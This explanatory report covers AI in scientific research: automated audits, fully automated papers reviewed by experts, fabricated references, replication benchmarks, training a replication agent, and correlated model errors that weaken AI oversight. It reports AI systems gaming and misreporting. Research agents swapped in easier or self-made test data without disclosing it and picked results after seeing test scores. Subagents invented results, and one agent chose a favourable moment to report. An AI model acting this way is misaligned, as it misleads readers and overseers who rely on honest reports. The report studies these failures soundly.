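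The original paper had also reported that the agencies' method gives a smaller fall, of 7 points. A recalculation could settle the factual question of whether the right figure is 7 points or between 8 and 10, but the choice of whether to use the agencies' method at all is contested.

The audit's objection to a 2026 working paper by Ben Tippet and Zucman is easier to check. The paper proposes a minimum tax of 2% a year on British fortunes above £100 million, with a credit for income tax already paid. It assumes that everyone above this threshold pays income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth. According to the audit, a study the paper cites assumes 1.2% for fortunes between £100 million and £1 billion. At that rate, a household with £200 million would owe an extra £1.6 million instead of £3.6 million, and the audit lowers the revenue estimate from £10.41 billion to £8.01 billion.

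Anyone can check whether the cited study gives 1.2%. If it does, the paper needs to explain why it used a lower rate. Finding 1.2% there still would not prove that £8.01 billion is correct, because the cited study could be wrong too. EconoTimes adds that the paper describes itself as a discussion document that has not been peer reviewed.

The audit's agents could not rebuild one paper's numbers from the public data files. The audit also counts this as a problem, although such a failure does not necessarily mean that the paper is wrong.

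Economists who know these data well can disagree for years, as Saez, Zucman and Thomas Piketty have with Gerald Auten and David Splinter over how much income the richest 1% of Americans receive. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, attribute three quarters of the gap between the two sets of estimates to eight differences in method. In Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter agreed that adding unreported income should barely change the top 1%'s share, but argued that his opponents' method raised it. An automated auditor that takes one side's method as the standard will find large errors in the other side's papers.

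Estimates for the California tax differed even more. According to KJZZ's *Two economists studied California's billionaire tax. They reached wildly different conclusions* (2026), Zucman estimated in an analysis he co-wrote that the tax could raise about $100 billion. Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros estimated that it would cost the state $39 billion, because billionaires would leave and stop paying income tax there.

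A change of method does not always overturn a finding. Pielke used Claude Code to repeat the 1999 study he wrote with Chris Landsea, which had found greater hurricane damage in the United States in La Niña years than in El Niño years. The original method gave the same result. He then updated the temperature record, the damage adjustment method and the threshold for classifying years. The number of El Niño years between 1925 and 1997 fell from 22 to 20, and the number of La Niña years rose from 22 to 23. A checker that compared only these counts would report two mismatches, though neither is an error.

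### What a one-sided list of errors can show

Of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction in the Saez and Zucman audit, 97% made the paper's claim look stronger than it should. Random slips would be split more evenly between strengthening and weakening the claim. Honest researchers can produce such a pattern if they check unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones, or if they repeatedly choose assumptions that seem natural to them and happen to favour their view.

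The grading may also have produced part of the pattern. The third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim. A mistake that makes the claim look too weak does not undermine it, so the agent may have graded it as minor, which would leave it out of the 97%. The auditors may have looked harder for overstatements than for understatements.

One test would be to run the same audit on papers by economists who reach opposite conclusions, such as Auten and Splinter or Rauh. If about 97% of the problems there also overstated the papers' claims, the pattern would probably come from the audit's procedure. A much more even split would suggest that the original pattern reflects something about Saez and Zucman's papers. This comparison is harder to run because the anonymous auditor did not publish the underlying code or data. Pielke argues that replications must be replicable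 too, because AI will produce false claims of error as well as genuine ones.

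## Studies of papers produced with AI

The number of reported mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose between 2021 and 2025, but nobody recorded which authors had used AI. Studies of papers known to involve AI can examine its effects more directly. AI can contribute to a paper in three quite different ways:

- **AI-assisted writing:** people do the research, and a language model drafts or polishes the text or suggests references.
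- **AI analysis:** people choose the question and write the paper, but an agent analyses the data.
- **Full automation:** an AI system plans the study, runs the experiments and writes the paper.

The closest evidence on AI analysis comes from the tests in which agents rebuilt published results. Kohler and colleagues found that the same model, given the same data and instructions, often did a substantially different analysis. Such differences could enter a paper even if people wrote every sentence, but the tests don't show how often researchers would notice them.

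### Two automated papers and their expert reviewers

Fully automated research has been studied most closely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. Each paper's original authors, who had already spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

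One question was whether changing a language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can control its personality traits separately. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The alarm had to go off when new data differed from the old in a way that made the predictions less accurate.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, and GPU time for experiments. The original authors gave these scores:

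| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The worst problems were in the reasoning. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. It also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions, but the main text and the appendix describe different tests for triggering it. In the personality paper, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. The reviewer pointed out that this measure may be circular, because a model could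 learn to use cheerful words without changing in any deeper way.

Rerunning the code would catch none of these problems. The agents supplied a script that reproduces every result, so the numbers would probably match. A checker would have to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers, which is closer to the work of a good referee.

The agents were honest by this report's standards. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the TabPFN reviewer praised their openness about limitations. However, the other reviewer found the writing so dense and heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done and found, which can make even an honest paper harder to check.

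### Five failures in the logs

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why the papers were poor, and identified five recurring failures:

- **Poor judgement of what merits publication.** The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and settled on a direction too early. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When a reviewer criticised the design of a study, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment.
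- **Failure to abandon dead ends.** The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours. It never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents spent less than half of their credit. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.
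- **Instruction drift.** The agents acknowledged rules early on and later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The agents got plenty of criticism from their AI reviewer, which saw only the finished PDF. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the experts, but it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. It was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

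To test whether the model or scaffold had caused the earlier failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money moving between hypotheses, so it could afford only small experiments on the one it chose. Its paper again made no new contribution, had misformatted figures and lacked appendices. The agent improved on the earlier run in one respect, because it found and used a dataset with a real shift rather than an artificial one. It also reported its negative result honestly.

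Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though the flaws they described are specific enough for others to check. Kirgis and colleagues also required the agents to produce a paper, so an agent could not stop when it had nothing to report. Rejections also don't measure how many errors a paper contains, since a correct paper can still be too slight to publish.

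### Automated papers that passed an automated review

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) tested full automation on more papers, but with older systems. They summarised eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025 and gave each topic to six systems that write papers automatically. Most of these systems ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

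Three of the 48 attempts produced no manuscript, and eight of the 45 manuscripts were too short to review. The other 37 went to the reviewing system of a conference for AI-written papers, where three AI reviewers assessed each one. The system accepted ten, including five by Agent Laboratory.

Three people with research experience in machine learning then reviewed each of the ten. They mostly recommended rejection, which fits the other evidence that AI reviewers are too generous. In 59% of these human reviews, the reviewer reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

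The 59% is a share of reviews, not of papers, and corresponds to about 18 of 30 reviews. Those reviews could all concern the same six papers or be spread over all ten. The category is also broad, covering both invented experiments and conclusions that go too far. The reviewers knew that AI had written everything, which may have made them more suspicious. But these were the ten papers that had passed the automated review, so the rate among the other 27 could well be higher.

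Some of the problems were obvious. The only paper by AI Researcher that the automated review accepted had unfilled placeholders where the names of datasets and measures should have been. Every human reviewer gave it a strong reject.

Other fabrications were probably much harder to see. CycleResearcher had the lowest rate of reported fabrication, at 33%, but it only generates text and cannot run experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers has no experiment behind it. Its papers may have contained fewer such results or, more worryingly, reviewers may often have failed to recognize them. Gaddipati and colleagues said that CycleResearcher wrote more fluently than the other systems, and they did not check any system's underlying experiments.

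### What the logs show and the paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how two fully automated systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, produced their papers. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. The task was invented, so it could not have been in any model's training data.

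To find out whether the systems trained on their test data, Luo and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test examples at random. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only about 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score would mean that something was wrong.

Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data. However, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in another after replacing the test data with a subset or with data it had generated itself, and its papers sometimes omitted this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. According to the log of one of these runs, it made its own dataset to speed up the work.

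The reported accuracy in that run was 50.4%, well below the 70% limit, so the score was no reason to suspect the substitution. The 100% scores were suspicious only because Luo and colleagues knew the limit. Readers of an ordinary paper rarely know the highest possible score.

Both systems also let test results influence which experiment they reported. This inflates the reported scores even if each one was measured correctly. Suppose a system tries 20 methods that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 1,000 examples. The best of the 20 will typically score almost 73% by luck alone. If the paper reports only that method, readers will see an improvement that doesn't exist.

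Luo and colleagues tested for this by giving each system sets of five candidate experiments, ranked by their results on the training data and on separate validation data, which researchers use to choose between methods. The AI Scientist v2 never selected the lowest-ranked candidate when the test results agreed with this ranking, but selected it 49% of the time when they reversed the test results. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

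They then tested whether an automated checker could detect such problems. For each of four types of problem, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Problem | Detected from the paper alone | False alarms | Detected with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy test datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
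| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing measures of success | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results after seeing the test scores | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| **Overall** | **47.0%** | **44.3%** | **78.3%** | **30.0%** |

The checker was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

The gap is partly due to how Luo and colleagues built the test. The systems rarely or never trained on test data or misused measures on their own, so Luo and colleagues inserted these problems by hand. For training on test data, they changed the code and the logs, which may have left little or no trace in the paper. But selection after seeing the test scores occurred naturally, and the detection rate for that problem also doubled, with almost no change in false alarms.

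A current model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash if given the same logs. It may not do much better if given only the paper, because no reader can recover an experiment left out of the paper. The false-alarm rate of 30% is too high for routine use, because if one project in ten had a given problem, only about 22% of the checker's alarms would be correct.

The logs in Kirgis and colleagues' study also contained errors that never reached the papers. In five cases, a subagent (a helper given a task by the main agent) invented or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents' work and caught all five errors. A reader of the finished papers would not have known that this checking had kept them out.

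Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code of automated research. This is reasonable because an AI system can record every step as it works. People rarely keep records this complete, so a fully automated paper with its logs could be easier to check in this respect than an ordinary one.

### Fabricated references

Language models sometimes produce references to papers that do not exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for such references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. In the opening of their letter to *The Lancet*, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, they explain that reviewers miss these references because they often have the right format, a plausible date and the names of real researchers.

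The team's system checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 that were probably fake, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
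|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

By these figures, the rate rose about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026. News reports mention a 12-fold rise, but that figure may be based on references rather than papers.

The true rates are probably higher. According to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, the number a large medical database gives each article. These made up 23% of the total, and invented references seem especially likely to lack a genuine identifier. The team also estimated the system's precision but not its recall, so nobody knows how many fakes it missed.

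The audit covers published papers in general and doesn't record how they were produced. The team could not determine what caused the increase. AI-assisted writing is the most obvious explanation, but the team also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fake papers. The error is honest when an author accepts a chatbot's suggested reference without looking it up. Such errors are easy to correct, but Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that 98.4% of the flagged papers remain uncorrected.

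ICLR screened its 2026 submissions for invented references before publication (ICLR, 2026). An automated system looked up references in standard databases and on the web, but it had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English. The senior reviewers responsible for each submission therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged submission. The conference rejected every submission with a confirmed fake reference and let authors appeal.

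Papers have so many references that false alarms are hard to avoid. Those in Topaz's audit have about 51 each. At that length, a checker that wrongly flags one real reference in 1,000 would raise a false alarm on about 50 of every 1,000 papers. At the early 2026 rate, only three or four of those 1,000 papers would contain a fake reference.

References are nevertheless easy to check, because the checker can look them up in a database that is independent of the paper. It needs neither the authors' data nor any understanding of the research, and a person can usually settle a disputed case in minutes. Most other errors cannot be checked against a list. A database can confirm that a cited paper is real, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it. It also cannot show that a program has swapped the labels for maths and reading, so a conference could eliminate fake references without reducing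 the number of wrong results.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the rate of serious errors in AI-assisted papers with the rate in unassisted papers of the same kind. Gaddipati and colleagues' reviewers and Luo and colleagues' checker assessed only automated papers. Kirgis and colleagues had human papers on the same two questions, but nobody reviewed both versions without knowing which was which. Topaz's team compared papers by year rather than by how they were written. We also can't infer the rate of fabrication in AI-assisted papers from the high rates in automated ones, because in AI-assisted work a person ran the experiments and can correct the text.

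A proper comparison would need many papers. Suppose that 10% of unassisted papers and 15% of AI-assisted papers contain a serious error. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study would need about 680 papers of each kind, even if its checkers found every error. If they found only 60% of the errors, it would need about 1,200 of each.

The checkers' recall might also differ between the two groups, as it may have between the 2021 and 2025 NeurIPS papers. If more polished writing made errors in AI-assisted papers harder to find, the study could miss a real difference. Researchers could check for this by planting the same errors in both kinds of paper and measuring how many the checkers find in each.

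## How strong automated replication could become

The best reason to expect rapid progress is how much better agents have become at rerunning released code. They failed most of CORE-Bench's tasks in 2024, but Nadgir and colleagues found that they passed nearly all of them by 2026. Agents may not improve as quickly at rebuilding a result from a paper's description. When they rerun code, they get constant feedback because the program either crashes or produces the requested output. But if they write their own program, they can get a plausible number without finding out whether they followed the paper's method.

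### Is reimplementation catching up?

Comparing scores from different benchmarks can't show how strong automated replication could become. The highest average score for an agent was 21% in PaperBench's main test in 2025 and 59% on *PaperBenchX* in 2026, but the two benchmarks use different papers, software and rubrics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that only repeating the same test on later models shows progress.

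PaperBenchX allows two such comparisons, because it gave the same 93 tasks to an earlier and a later model from each of two companies:

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: average 55.1%, 9 tasks fully reproduced | GPT-6 Astra: average 59.1%, 13 tasks |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: average 58.0%, 11 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1: average 58.2%, 12 tasks |

Both later models did better, but the gains are small. Even the four extra tasks GPT-6 Astra reproduced could be due to chance. Comparing one model with its successor is also not enough to show a trend.

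PaperBench could show progress over a longer period. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and a new system called AiScientist on PaperBench's original 20 papers. But it used GPT-5.4 as the judge, while the 2025 scores came from o3-mini, so the change of judge could explain part of any difference in scores. Regrading the 2025 attempts with GPT-5.4 would separate the judge's effect from changes in performance. One full evaluation with that judge costs about $832, which discourages repeats.

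Reimplementation is probably improving, then, but these comparisons don't show how fast.

### Training an agent on replication

Progress could speed up if developers train models on replication itself. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) point out that developers have mostly trained agents on well-specified problems, whereas a replicator has to infer what the paper leaves out. They built Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 papers, and trained an agent called Faraday on the 242 tasks that come from machine-learning papers. They held back the other 68, from papers that apply AI to other sciences, for testing.

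Each task asks the agent to recreate one figure:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds a figure that shows results and removes it from the paper.
2. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for the task without seeing the figure. The agent never sees this rubric.
3. The agent gets the rest of the paper, 60 minutes and a seventh of a data-centre GPU. If the original experiment is too large, it has to run a faithful smaller version.
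4. GPT-5.5 acts as the judge. It sees the original figure and has ten minutes to inspect the agent's code and logs, and it can rerun the code.
5. The judge gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria, and the average is the reward. The criteria are resemblance to the figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to its method, good use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity.

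During training, the agent makes eight attempts at each task, and the training program compares them. Suppose the judge grades one attempt three times and gives it 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, for an average of 0.7. If the other seven attempts average 0.5, this one is 0.2 better, so training makes the agent more likely to repeat the choices it made in that attempt. Averaging several grades reduces the risk of rewarding an attempt because of one lucky grade.

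An attempt can contain many turns that don't all deserve equal credit, so the judge also assigns a weight to each turn. For example, it might give 2 to the turn where the agent chose the right experiment, 0.7 to the one where it ran the experiment and 0.3 to the one where it tidied the plot. If the three turns are equally long, the weights average 1, so the advantage of 0.2 becomes 0.4, 0.14 and 0.06 and the total stays the same.

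Falck and colleagues used both techniques only in about the last quarter of training. When they removed the turn weights from a late version of the agent, training collapsed after about 50 steps. Earlier stages had worked without the weights, so the technique may matter most for keeping an already good agent stable.

### How Faraday compared with larger models

Faraday is a trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and can delegate coding to GPT-5.5, a far larger model. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.5 did better with a trained supervisor than without one, not that a small model working alone can outperform it. The supervisor's training was essential, because the untrained Qwen model also took part in RECLAIM and scored lowest of all the agents, even though it too could use GPT-5.5.

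By the judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out ones. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first on about a third of the tasks. The held-out result is more informative because Faraday was trained on the other tasks. Its average lead on the held-out tasks was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues tried to close the gap by having Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times, but this made little difference.

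One task shows what the training may have taught. The agent had to train a small neural network to produce a regular rhythm, and the first attempts failed. Faraday's coding tool then began to set the network's connections by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network, as the paper required. GPT-5.5 on its own steered the network towards the right behaviour and then picked a favourable moment to report. Falck and colleagues chose this example from the tasks with the largest gaps in score, so it isn't typical.

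All the agents scored lower on more recent papers, which often most need checking. Falck and colleagues suspect this is because models have seen less about these papers in training and because the experiments are harder to scale down to run within an hour.

Faraday and Claude also attempted eight figures at full scale, with up to eight hours and eight GPUs. Faraday scored higher on five of the eight, which is too few to show that its advantage holds in longer experiments.

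### What human experts thought

Falck and colleagues asked experts who had or were working towards a PhD to rank attempts without knowing which agent had made them. For one study, they selected tasks on which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both rivals. The experts put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, compared with about 14 expected by chance. This is good evidence that a large lead in the judge's scores usually reflects something experts also value, but it doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday on an average task.

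In the other study, Falck and colleagues tested the judge on harder cases, the tasks where it disagreed most with a simpler judge that had no task-specific rubric. When the two judges ranked a pair of attempts in opposite orders, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time. With 76 rankings across ten tasks, this preference could be due to chance (p = 0.109). The experts also disagreed a lot with each other, so their rankings are not a firm standard for comparing the judges.

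### Does the agent learn what the judge likes?

Training on a judge's scores teaches a model whatever raises those scores, which may differ from good replication. Testing on new subjects doesn't rule this out, because the same judge graded the held-out tasks. GPT-5.5 was the judge, Faraday's coding tool and one of the models it was compared with. If the judge favoured GPT-5.5's style of code, that could help explain Faraday's lead over Claude, but less so its lead over GPT-5.5, which would have benefited too.

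On the training tasks, Faraday led in resemblance to the figure, support for the claim and depth of experiments, but only matched Claude in faithfulness to the method and integrity. Faraday may have learned to produce convincing results more than to follow papers closely, or it may simply have learned to complete more of each experiment. The human rankings make the first explanation less likely where Faraday's lead was large. Blind rankings of randomly chosen tasks would be a better test, as would fixed numerical targets like RECLAIM's.

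A more serious problem for checking papers is that the reward partly depends on agreeing with them. In the tutoring example, an agent that correctly found a gain of 1 point in maths would not match the published figure or support the paper's claim. It could lose all credit on two of the five criteria and score at most 0.6. Training on many such papers could teach an agent to confirm mistakes.

Falck and colleagues mostly avoided this by using well-known papers. They acknowledge that a larger collection would include results that don't replicate, and would need judges that recognise such results and agents that report them honestly. One of their own experiments, in which Claude wrote 20 variants of existing tasks, shows why. Half of the variants changed the paper's claim, usually to its opposite, and Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20. Falck and colleagues cautiously interpret this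 as a sign that Faraday's skills extend to new research. But the judge had never been validated on invented claims, so a high score may also reflect skill at supporting a false claim.

If developers can solve this problem, they won't run out of material. Falck and colleagues estimate that three machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 such tasks a year. Improvements in coding tools may also add to the benefits of training. A partly trained Faraday that had worked only with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better with GPT-5.5, without further training.

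### What it would cost to check a whole conference

RECLAIM gives a rough idea of the price. Salunkhe and colleagues spent $4,835 on 396 runs, or $12.21 per run. They drew their papers from the 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers that are also on arXiv, so one attempt at each would cost

3,414 × $12.21 ≈ $42,000.

At the same prices, a serious check of the conference would cost at least this much, because RECLAIM tested only one result per paper, left out the most expensive experiments, and used fairly cheap models. The figure also excludes the cost of grading.

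The runs also cost less because the agents gave up early. GPU time made up 78% of the cost, although the agents used less than a fifth of the GPU time they were allowed. If they had used all of it, each run would have cost about $54, and the whole conference about $180,000.

The cost per confirmed result is more useful than the cost per attempt:

| Agent | Cost per run | Papers reproduced | Cost per confirmed reproduction |
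|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $6.17 | 10 | $61 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $10.45 | 13 | $80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $13.66 | 27 | $50 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $18.56 | 23 | $80 |
| **All four** | **$12.21** | **73** | **$66** |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost more than twice as much per run as MiniMax-M2.7 but less per confirmed reproduction, so a stronger model can be cheaper overall.

Spending $42,000 would confirm about 630 papers at $66 each. Attempts on the other 2,800 or so would fail, which is little evidence that those papers are wrong. Even spending $66 on every paper, about $225,000 in total, would not confirm them all, because agents would keep failing on the hardest ones. Investigating each failure for just two hours would take an expert 5,600 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Better agents would save money mainly by leaving fewer failures to investigate.

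Pielke expects AI to lead to an "avalanche" of replications. He argues that researchers have had little reason to check old work, because it takes a lot of effort and earns little credit, and that AI removes much of the effort. His forecast is plausible, but he gives no date or number, and he predicts how many replications people will attempt rather than how reliable they will be.

Pielke also cites a working paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington, in which former journal editors preferred AI reviews to strong human ones in 26 of 30 blind comparisons. This result is encouraging for checks done by reading a paper, but it doesn't show that agents can rebuild experiments.

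### Which limits could disappear

**Stronger models** could prevent many current failures. In RECLAIM, 223 of the 299 labeled failed runs involved a problem such as choosing the wrong experiment, not checking the new code or failing to get a program to run. A better agent could avoid most of these problems and would be less likely to stop early. It might also succeed in some of the other 76 runs, which followed the method but did not reproduce the published number.

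Researchers would still have to show that the agent was reliable enough for its failures to count against a paper. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday failed on several results they were confident were sound. Tests on papers known to be reproducible can measure how often this happens, but they take a lot of work. PaperBenchX's 93 tasks took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work.

**Money** matters most for large experiments. The 96 hours on an H100 that RECLAIM allows cost $192 at the price Salunkhe and colleagues used. At that price, repeating a training run that used 1,000 H100s for 30 days would cost about $1.4 million, however good the agent was. Money can also pay for commercial software and access to closed models. As agents become more persistent, more of them will run into limits on time and computing. Salunkhe and colleagues cite NatureBench, a benchmark with a four-hour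 limit, where a lack of time or budget already caused 24.4% of failed runs.

**Disclosure** by authors would remove obstacles that more money or a more capable model can't reliably overcome. About 5% of the 687 NeurIPS papers that Salunkhe and colleagues sorted were impossible to test because something essential was unavailable. A stronger model may guess a missing setting, but it can't recreate a private dataset or recover the exact weights of an unreleased model.

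**New experiments** are needed to test many claims about the world. An agent can find the swapped labels in the tutoring study's program in minutes, but someone has to tutor more pupils to find out whether the effect holds elsewhere. An agent can simulate an antenna, but only a measurement can show that the real antenna behaves as predicted. AI could help design such studies and analyse the data, but a study that follows pupils for a school year would still take a school year.

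These would leave some disputes over what a result means unsettled, such as the one over who bears the corporate tax in the audit of Saez and Zucman's papers. An automated checker could calculate the result under every reasonable assumption, but economists could accept all the calculations and still disagree about which one should be the headline result.

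## Why honest errors may become harder to catch

Stronger agents, more money and fuller disclosure would help checkers find more errors. But the number of errors that reach readers also depends on how authors respond to the checkers, which models write and check the papers, and how many papers there are. These factors could make honest errors harder to catch even as checkers improve.

### Authors remove the errors a checker can find

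One argument for this starts from how authors are likely to use a good checker. It has three premises:

1. A checker finds some kinds of error easily and usually misses others.
2. Authors run the checker before they submit a paper, and fix what it flags.
3. The journal then runs a similar checker on the submission.

Suppose a batch of draft papers contains 100 errors, of which 80 are easy to find and 20 are hard. The checker has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one.

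| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Authors find and fix | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Errors in the submissions | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Journal finds | 7.2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Errors left after both checks | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 |

The checker's recall falls from 74% to 35% (9 of 26), although the checker hasn't changed and the papers have improved. A test with freshly planted errors would not show this drop, because the authors have had no chance to fix those errors, so an editor who relied on it would still expect the checker to catch 74%.

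Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also falls. Suppose the 100 errors are in 100 different papers out of 1,000, and the checker wrongly flags 10% of sound papers. If only the journal runs the checker, 74 of its 164 alarms are correct, or 45%. If authors run it first, 9 of the journal's roughly 106 alarms are correct, or 8%. The real drop may be smaller, because authors would probably reword the passages that set off false alarms.

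If AI lets researchers write four times as many papers with the same number of errors in each, 68 errors remain after both checks, compared with 26 when only the journal checked the original batch. Each paper is still about a third less likely to contain an error than before. The change therefore helps someone reading a single paper, but it is bad for anyone who has to keep errors out of the literature as a whole.

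These figures assume the second check has an independent chance of finding each error. If the checker always misses the same errors, all 26 remain after the journal's check. Real checkers seem to fall between these extremes, as o3 did in its repeated runs on SPOT's papers.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides a more direct test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in a new session and found 56 of the 150 errors (37%). A second review by the same model found only 8 of the remaining 94 (9%). Even the weakest of the three review runs found 29 errors, and a random selection of 29 would have included about 18 of those 94.

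This supports the argument, but the exact rates are uncertain because a program matched the reviews to the planted errors and nobody checked its matches by hand. The program compared the words in each review with a Korean answer key, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have missed some correct findings.

Low recall on submissions is partly a sign of success, since the authors have already fixed the errors that the checker would have found. The third premise also need not hold, and a journal would gain more from a different kind of check than from a second run of the same one. If authors have used a reading check, for example, the journal can have an agent rebuild the main result from the raw data, which could expose errors like the swapped labels in the tutoring study.

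### Models that make the same mistakes

The model that writes an analysis, or a similar model, may also check it. If the first model misuses a statistical test, a checker that makes the same mistake will approve the result. The size of this risk depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to measure how often pairs of models make the same mistake. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will often agree simply by both being right. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. When both models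 were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even after the analysis accounted for developer and other shared features.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. Their measure builds on a simple correction for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

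Here "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probability a model gives to each answer.

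Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of such questions the smaller Qwen was right 41% of the time and the Llama 51%. They note that they found a correlation and have not shown that similarity causes the favouritism.

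Shared errors reduce the value of a panel of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable, because people also disagreed about many of these sentences.

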